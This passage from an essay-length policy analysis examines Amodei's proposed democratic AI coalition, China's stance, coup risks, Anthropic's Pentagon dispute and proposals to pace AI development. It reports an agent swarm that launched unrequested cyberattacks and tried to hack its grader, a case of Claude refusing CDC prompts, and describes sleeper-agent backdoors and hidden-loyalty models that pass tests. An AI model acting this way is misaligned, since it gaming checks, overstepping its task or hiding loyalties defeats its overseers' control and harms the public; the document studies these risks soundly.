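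Resilience avoids many of these problems. Frelinger and Mueller base their "Rideout" strategy on it, drawing on what made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter new weapons that its rivals build with AI. In the example above, if these measures cut the rival's chance of winning from 40% to 20%, the rival would no longer expect to gain from war, even if it believed none of the coalition's promises. The coalition could combine resilience with a lead.

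So far, China has responded to the American lead by building its own chip industry and copying American models, which is closer to the espionage side of Katzke and Futerman's dilemma than to war. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expect that China would make better use of it, and they would then have little reason to destroy research they hoped to benefit from. This could change if the coalition stopped the copying and widened its lead to a year or two, so the recent calm is weak evidence about what would happen if the strategy worked.

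### How has China responded?

Chinese officials do not appear to have replied to Amodei's essay directly, but they have objected for years to the policies it recommends. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI, and condemned efforts to disrupt the supply chain. A coalition of democracies that withheld chips would be an exclusive group of this kind and would disrupt the supply chain.

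China has also proposed an alternative. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing wants to base in Shanghai. The organisation would appeal to many of the countries that Amodei hopes to attract, and it would require much less of them than his entente would. But China gives up little by making these statements, and a country that is behind has an interest in criticising monopolies. The statements show what Beijing objects to, but they are poor evidence of how it would act if it were ahead.

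Chinese and Western views on the risk of an AI race sometimes overlap. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition over AI could become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The next month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, said that worsening relations between China and the United States were making it harder to manage AI's risks. In March 2024, leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines, such as a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

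It is less clear that China's government is racing for AGI in the sense Tegmark and Amodei mean. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services, and aims for over 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about the misuse of AI in general became concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. If Beijing does not expect AGI to be decisive, it has little reason to attack, but Washington also has less reason to race. However, public plans reveal little about military thinking, and Amodei could reply that China might change course quickly if it became convinced AGI was close.

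Some Chinese researchers object to both the tone and the content of Anthropic's position. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-China statements". Such reactions make it harder for democracies to attract the best researchers, which Anthropic wants them to do.

Chinese strategists' writing on nuclear weapons may be more relevant to the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman say these strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the two sides need not have equal forces as long as each remains vulnerable to the other. On this view, China could accept a stronger United States but would see an American attempt to escape that vulnerability as a threat to its survival. The coalition could therefore lead in AI without provoking an attack if it convinced Beijing that it would not use the lead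 to disarm China. Amodei's 2024 offer does not include such a promise.

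## Could the strategy concentrate power in too few hands?

A coalition that kept the peace with China could still endanger its own citizens, its weaker members and the countries outside it. Under the strategy, democracies would build better versions of many of the tools that Amodei fears in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, and a fairly small number of people in Washington and at a few companies would control them.

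### How could a few people seize power in a democracy?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, gives the most detailed answer. Like Amodei, it starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people to cooperate, but it applies this to established democracies. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. The paper describes three ways in which AI better than human experts could remove the need for such cooperation.

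A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only one leader. Soldiers and officials in a democracy owe their loyalty to a constitution, and some of them will act on that loyalty. An AI system's loyalty depends on what its makers manage to build into it, and a president could request a new drone force that never refused an order.

The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret, by training a model that passes every test but serves one person once it is running in weapons or government offices. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Anthropic researchers showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. Their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. A later Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden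 Objectives* (2025), was more encouraging. Researchers gave a model a concealed goal, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data. A government that buys a finished model would be in roughly the same position.

Insiders could also keep the best AI for themselves. A few officials or executives with sole use of millions of AI workers could find flaws in military software, plan strategy and design weapons faster than any institution could respond. This would not require AI with hidden loyalties, because the AI would be working for the people officially in charge of it.

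Davidson and colleagues think a group with these advantages could stage a military coup, build its own armed force, or take office legally and then dismantle the checks on its power. It would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

An illegal order is more likely to succeed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. As a rough illustration, suppose an order needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If five people can do the same work with AI, it succeeds about 77% of the time. Real soldiers influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low, but the difference would still be large.

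The scenario requires that governments hand a lot of dangerous work to AI and that nobody else has AI good enough to resist them. Neither is true yet, and governments can still choose how much work to hand over.

### Does a national lead make a coup likelier?

People plotting to seize power in their own country benefit from having better AI than everyone else there. The coalition's lead over other countries does not automatically give them that advantage. The United States could be two years ahead of China while ten companies offered equally good models to the army, the courts, newspapers and opposition parties.

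But the way the coalition would gain and use its lead makes the domestic gap harder to avoid. To achieve military superiority, it would have to put AI into drones, cyberweapons and command systems quickly and in large numbers, which would create the force that a plotter would want to capture. To protect its lead from Chinese spies, it would have to let fewer people see the best models. A company that uses its newest model internally for months before selling it also has an advantage over every customer, and each month of that head start matters more as AI progress speeds up.

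A lead would also make a successful coup much worse. If someone overthrew American democracy today, China, Russia, Britain and France would still have armies and nuclear weapons to resist an American dictator. If the coalition had achieved "robust military superiority", whoever captured the American government would inherit it and could establish the global dictatorship that Amodei fears.

A defender could reply that China's rulers would not need a coup to misuse a lead in AI, because they already govern without elections or independent courts. A small chance that a leading democracy falls to a coup may be better than a near certainty that a leading autocracy stays autocratic. This reply is good if the chance is small, which depends on the safeguards.

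### Amodei's safeguards

In January 2026 Amodei proposed a general rule that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance of a government's own people and mass propaganda illegitimate under any circumstances. Existing law might not prevent such surveillance. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

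Dario Amodei finds it harder to set limits on autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, because democracies need them for defence. His main fear is that too few people would have "fingers on the button", so that a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee such weapons.

The concern that too few people could order a drone attack is more useful than the general rule that democracies should not come to resemble China. Every army wants better drones, so the rule gives little guidance about them. A government can, however, set by law how many people must agree before drones attack.

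In June Amodei turned these principles into four proposals for legislators:

- Fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority.
- Governments could not use such weapons at home, including for law enforcement.
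- Police and intelligence agencies could no longer get round privacy law by buying people's data from private companies and analysing it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action.

Together with his proposal for outside testing of the most powerful models, these cover some routes to a coup much better than others.

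| Route | Amodei's main safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys only a leader | Weapons answer to courts and legislatures, and stay out of domestic use | Whether the executive could disable the switch |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Outside testing before release | The four risks in the tests do not include helping someone seize power |
| A few insiders with the best AI | Equal AI for citizens in legal disputes | Everything that happens before release or outside a legal dispute |

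The off switch might be too slow, because a drone swarm could finish its attack before a court met. Weapons that seek out legitimate authority would avoid the delay, but they would have to determine who was legitimate. The most dangerous moment might be a disputed election in which two people claimed to be commander-in-chief.

The domestic ban is probably the strongest of the four, since armed drones over an American city are much easier to notice than misuse of data. Even if the loophole on purchases were closed, agencies could still run AI on data they already hold, such as tax and immigration records. Equal access to AI would help a small business in a dispute with a regulator, but someone under secret surveillance would not know to ask for it.

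The testing proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Testers looking for signs that a model has escaped control might find a hidden loyalty by accident. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors look for one deliberately and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Amodei could add both without changing the rest of his plan.

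### The Pentagon dispute

By then Anthropic had tried to hold the American military to two limits. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Defence Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

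The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that were not foreseen when existing laws were written. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

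On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

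The two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, do not quite match the January essay, in which Amodei treats propaganda as a clear case and autonomous weapons as a hard one. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested largely on Claude's limitations at the time, so it would weaken as Claude improved, while the objection to mass surveillance would not.

The government argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, made a practical argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier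 that reserves control over lawful uses. For example, an officer might have to find out during an operation how Anthropic interprets "mass surveillance".

This worry has a small precedent. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

Amodei accepts much of the principle. When he refused Hegseth's demand, he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the principle only allows the government to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It does not justify punishing the company for its terms. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves the executive to interpret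 laws that may be out of date. Members of Congress are elected too, so a law against AI-powered mass surveillance would have elected officials set the limit, as the government says they should.

The courts disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it was still discussing work with Anthropic on the Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin agreed that the department could choose any AI supplier.

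On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation under a different law, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology. In April the same court had refused to suspend the label while the case continued, emphasising that the country was in an active military conflict. A long contest with China would give governments many chances to make the same argument.

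On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse expected the full court to agree to the request because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December, which leaves the September ruling in force.

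Whichever side wins, a supplier's contract has turned out to be a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits or directly see how the department used Claude. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal did bring the question before the public and the courts, which a quieter company would not have done. But the strategy relies on close cooperation between governments and AI companies, and the American government treated Anthropic, which proposed the strategy, as a security risk for setting two conditions.

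### Companies that argue for the policy that favours them

Anthropic sells the AI that the strategy would make decisive, and it would benefit if the American government held back its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this kind of commercial interest has shaped American policy. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, warned in 2024 that the bill would let China take the lead.

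Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about selling chips to China, and each takes the position that serves its interests.

The article includes Amodei among those who spread the idea of a race. It overstates what his 2024 proposal asked of authoritarian countries in return for AI's benefits. He asked them only to stop competing with the democracies, but the article says they would become liberal democracies. It discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which would more likely make the article too kind to the company than too harsh.

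A company can be right about a policy that benefits it, but outsiders can learn something when it argues against its own interest. Anthropic lost government business over the two limits, and it told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also supports mandatory tests that could keep its own models off the market. This is fairly good evidence that its leaders believe what they say about misuse and safety. But the export controls it supports also serve its interest, so independent estimates of the chip gap deserve more weight than Anthropic's own.

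Even sincere company leaders could hold too much power. Amodei compares the danger from AI companies to that of the East India Company, which came to govern much of India, and thinks neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He wants AI companies to have more internal checks than ordinary firms, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose members of the company's board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In January Amodei also suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability, or manipulate public opinion with their products. Companies could make these promises without waiting for Congress, but could also easily withdraw them.

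### The United States, its allies and everyone else

Under the terms Amodei has proposed, members of the coalition would depend on a leader they could neither vote out nor overrule, and their armies and hospitals would run largely on American models. The allies have leverage for now because they help make the chips, but a country with millions of AIs working as engineers might eventually make chips without them.

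Davidson explores a more extreme possibility in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger, the leader keeps pulling away and could end up with the great majority of world output without conquering anyone. Its allies could then keep full legal sovereignty but have very little influence.

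American domestic politics could also affect allies directly. Hegseth's order against Anthropic covered business unrelated to the military, so a British or Japanese company with a Pentagon contract would presumably have had to stop using Claude even for its own accounting. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance applied only to Americans, so it would not have protected Germans or Koreans. Amodei's June conditions require members to reject AI-powered repression, but he does not say whether one member could use AI to monitor another's citizens. Allies have reason to ask, since Germany learned in 2013 that American intelligence had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

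It is also unclear who would decide which countries count as democracies, and existing rankings disagree. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, has classified India as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy, the same rating it has given the United States since 2016. Amodei writes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, without naming any. A coalition could suspend a small member that stopped holding fair elections, but it could hardly suspend the United States, which would supply most of its AI.

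Taiwan is a democracy, and the coalition would need its chip factories. But most governments do not recognise it as a state, and Beijing would see its membership in a military alliance as a serious provocation.

Countries outside the coalition would have no say. Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026) argues that this would make Amodei's safety rules less effective as well as less fair. A biological weapon designed with AI would also endanger non-members. Verifying compliance with rules against such weapons requires inspections wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust. Governments are also less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyberdefences and health systems that could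 not cope with an epidemic.

Ryan therefore wants authority over the most dangerous systems to rest with a body whose legitimacy "extends beyond any single coalition". The United Nations would work with regional organisations and independent assessors, and the General Assembly would start a process on verification before the next big advance in AI. The most exposed countries would help set testing standards. Ryan's model is nuclear governance, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency included rivals as well as friends.

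The model is less equal than this suggests, because the treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. Ryan acknowledges that verification is difficult, and notes that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 after a decade of work. Amodei would probably agree with part of the proposal. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but makes an exception for biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

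Ryan's argument is much weaker on repression. A body that included every government would include those that Amodei most wants to restrain, and they would not vote for limits on their own surveillance. A universal body could handle biological risks and loss of control while a smaller coalition handled defence and civil liberties. Both sides could accept that division, although the United States would have to let outsiders inspect American companies.

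### Other ways to organise the leading projects

The strategy does not require any particular arrangement of AI companies, but how they are arranged may affect the risk of a coup more than the size of the lead does. Aschenbrenner wanted a single project under the American government. Hadshar and Davidson argued against this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would put so much power in one place. A single project would be easier to protect from spies and would not race against American rivals, but nobody of comparable strength could check its leaders.

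Suppose each AI project has a 2% chance of containing a secret loyalty to its leader. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one is compromised is almost 10%. But if the military divides its systems equally among the five and a coup needs three of them, the chance that enough are compromised is below 0.01%. This protection disappears if one project is so far ahead that it could act alone, and shrinks if the companies train on one another's models and copy the same flaw.

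Having several suppliers protects a government from any one company, but it also lets the government replace a supplier that refuses, so competition alone does not protect the public from the government. The Pentagon dispute suggests that a law should also set the same limits for every supplier, so that an official who wanted to break the rules could not simply turn to a more cooperative company.

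An allied public-private partnership would spread control across countries as well. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Comsat, an American company, held 61% of the votes at first. An agreement that took effect in 1973 allocated votes according to use and capped each member's share at 40%. More than 100 countries eventually joined. Allies in an AI version could own part of the leading project, share its profits and gain votes over time. This would give them much more protection than Amodei's promise of sovereignty, and they could refuse to let an American president use the project against political opponents.

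The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat after nine years, when it was still far ahead in space. It would have less time to do the same with AI, and satellites that carry telephone calls were much easier to share than systems that can run a war. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also have to accept foreign governments as part-owners or partners. Intelsat also did not end the rivalry with Moscow, which set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

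## Can a coalition that wants to lead also slow down?

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale quickly. By September 2026 he wanted its companies to slow down, though not so much that China could overtake them. Slowing down makes it harder to stay ahead, because Chinese companies can use the time to catch up. Amodei's answer is that a lead gives American companies time to be cautious.

### The earlier case against slowing

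In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company did not build it, others soon would. If all the companies in democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going, because the technology is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce a ban.

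Amodei had little evidence for this prediction, because Washington had never tested it by offering Beijing a joint slowdown. Enforcement may also be more feasible than he suggested, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips in datacenters that are hard to hide. A government could still hide smaller projects or copies of a model it had already trained.

The January essay allowed for a slight slowdown. If democracies kept chips from autocracies, they would gain a few years and could spend some of that time building AI more carefully. Amodei had said in his 2025 interview with Schneider that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety.

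### What changed his mind

One of the two reasons Amodei gives for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is that AI is now helping to build its successors, which he fears could make it advance too fast for people to understand and control.

The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

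Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same flaws and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this. He says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Developers can learn far more from current models, so he now sees how they could use the extra time. He believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

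Public pressure may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views. Amodei published his essay four days later. But he says he had come to his view over the previous few months, and he probably did not make commitments on behalf of the whole company in four days.

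### The three steps

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
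3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The evaluators come first because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei borrowed the idea for the evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step at once.

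Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed by that evening. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

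The second step is harder. Amodei says that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading at the time and preparing to go public, and a limit on the pace of development could help whichever company was already ahead. This is a good reason for governments to set the limits, which Amodei also wants.

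In the essay's passage on China, Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, which he considers militarily dangerous. He cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in June called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). To protect the lead, Amodei would combine the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation with stronger security at AI companies.

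### How much time can a lead buy?

A coalition that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. Suppose it develops AI at half speed for 12 months while China continues at full speed. Measured in months of full-speed progress, the coalition advances six months and China advances 12, so the lead falls by six months. That would leave one month of a seven-month lead, the recent average, or 18 months of a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's target.

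A coalition that runs at a fraction *s* of full speed loses 1 − *s* months of its lead every month. A lead of *L* months therefore lasts *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months. The table shows how many months China takes to catch up.

| Lead at the start | At three-quarter speed | At half speed | If the coalition stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 12 months | 48 | 24 | 12 |
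| 24 months | 96 | 48 | 24 |

A coalition that wants to stay ahead can gain no more time by going slowly for a long period than by stopping. Suppose the coalition is 12 months from a dangerous capability at full speed, and China is seven months behind. China will have the capability in 19 months. At half speed the coalition would need 24 months and arrive five months after China. To arrive first, it must take less than 19 months, so it can gain less than seven extra months, whether it slows down or stops.

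A coalition can therefore use its lead to slow down for no longer than the length of that lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. In his November essay, he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, the coalition can get the time he wants only if it first widens its lead or if China slows down too.

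The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because it assumes China's speed does not depend on America's. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. If China slowed to three-quarter speed because it had less to copy, the coalition would lose three months in the example instead of six. The coalition would also lose less of its lead if it gave up only an acceleration that China did not share. Suppose AI researchers had doubled the coalition's pace, and a new rule brought it back to the old pace for a year. If China was still at the old pace, the coalition would keep its whole lead. If China had reached 1.5 times the old pace, the coalition would lose six months.

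But the coalition also has to know how far ahead it is. If it thinks it leads by eight months, it might plan to run at half speed for 16 months. If it actually leads by four, it would end up four months behind. Outside estimates of the lead have ranged from about three to nine months in the past year, and Chinese companies could hide their best models. A careful government would therefore give up only part of its apparent lead.

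### What Anthropic has slowed so far

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from general steps to legislation. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under these laws, the government could block both the release of a model and its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

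Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better new model to improve its future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would address the acceleration more directly than a limit on sales, because a company can still use a model for research while holding it back from customers.

Anthropic also announced voluntary measures. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into better AI.

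News reports such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the training delay, but the 14-day wait probably matters more for speed. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled both. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's engineers can continue other research, such as improving algorithms and running smaller experiments, while the big training run waits.

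The group's estimates for the waiting periods are larger. The table gives the median delay for two milestones, assuming companies wait after every improvement throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

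Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer period, which assume that the rule starts in January 2027, are very uncertain. The delay can be longer than a single waiting period because several generations of models wait in turn. If the United States adopted the 60–90 day rule and China did not, a seven-month lead might shrink to 2–3.5 months by the second milestone. That is about as much of the lead as one could responsibly give up, and Lifland still considers it far too little.

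The training delay is the opposite case. It gives up almost none of the lead because it slows dangerous capabilities so little. But Amodei said its purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the extra security stops China from stealing the model, the six-week delay could protect many months of lead, a benefit that the AI Futures Project's estimate does not include.

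### Can the coalition spend the same months twice?

In 2024, Amodei wanted the coalition to have a lead so that it could gain military superiority and attract members. In 2026, he also wanted the lead to give it time for safety work. A coalition that uses its lead for safety may not have enough left for the rest of the strategy.

The earlier examples show how little time a coalition could have for slowing down. A coalition 18 months ahead that needed 12 months to field new weapons had six months to spare, and would have none if it had already used six months of its lead on safety. The middle-income country choosing between American and Chinese AI would join only if the lead was almost eight months or more. A 12-month lead would be enough, but not if the coalition had used half of it on safety.

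The coalition can, to some extent, slow down for safety and build its strength at the same time. While companies wait before training a better model, armies can use the current one to help build weapons, and the coalition can share it with members. This works best after powerful AI arrives. Before then, the coalition would have less to build with, but time for safety would be most valuable because the most dangerous systems would not yet exist.

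Anthropic faces a smaller version of the same problem. Amodei argues that the company can lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because job candidates and customers prefer them. This works better if Anthropic is in front, but he admits that being in front also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its safety standards, and he considers those standards woefully inadequate. The coalition's lead may similarly speed up AI development in China, whose companies learn from American models and whose government has more reason to invest when it is behind.

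A coalition can lead and also slow down if it is willing to let its lead shrink. Slowing down is hard to reconcile with using the lead to impose terms on China. Amodei has not said how much of the lead he would be willing to give up, and under a slowdown "limited by the lead," American companies could give up all of it. A government that still hoped for "robust military superiority" would presumably end the slowdown much earlier.

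### Does slowing help China, or could America afford it alone?

Some critics think Amodei has already given away too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who posted that week about the importance of winning. Leavy is right that a one-sided slowdown narrows the gap. But Amodei's rule is meant to stop American companies from slowing so much that they fall behind, so the objection is most persuasive to someone who thinks the lead must never shrink, or that governments cannot measure it well enough to apply the rule.

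In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. America has about ten times as much compute as China, so he thinks it could meet those demands and easily keep its lead. If they slowed the coalition by 1–2%, its lead would shrink by only about four to seven days a year. This is a good argument for testing and reporting rules, but it does not cover a 60–90 day wait, which could shorten the lead by months. Alexander also notes that most people who want to pause AI altogether want a mutual pause.

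Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the government has other ways to hold China back. For this purpose, Amodei supports the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, which he had already backed in June, and a third bill on chip security.

Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. That fallback is close to what Amodei proposes now, so the two mainly disagree about what to try first.

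Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the risks can become "very small" if companies and governments make the right choices, and he hopes for a year or two. If he is right, a 24-month lead might just be enough, but the present lead is too short. Lifland thinks many years are necessary because researchers are not close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If he is right, even a 24-month lead is too short, and an agreement with China is the only way to get enough time.

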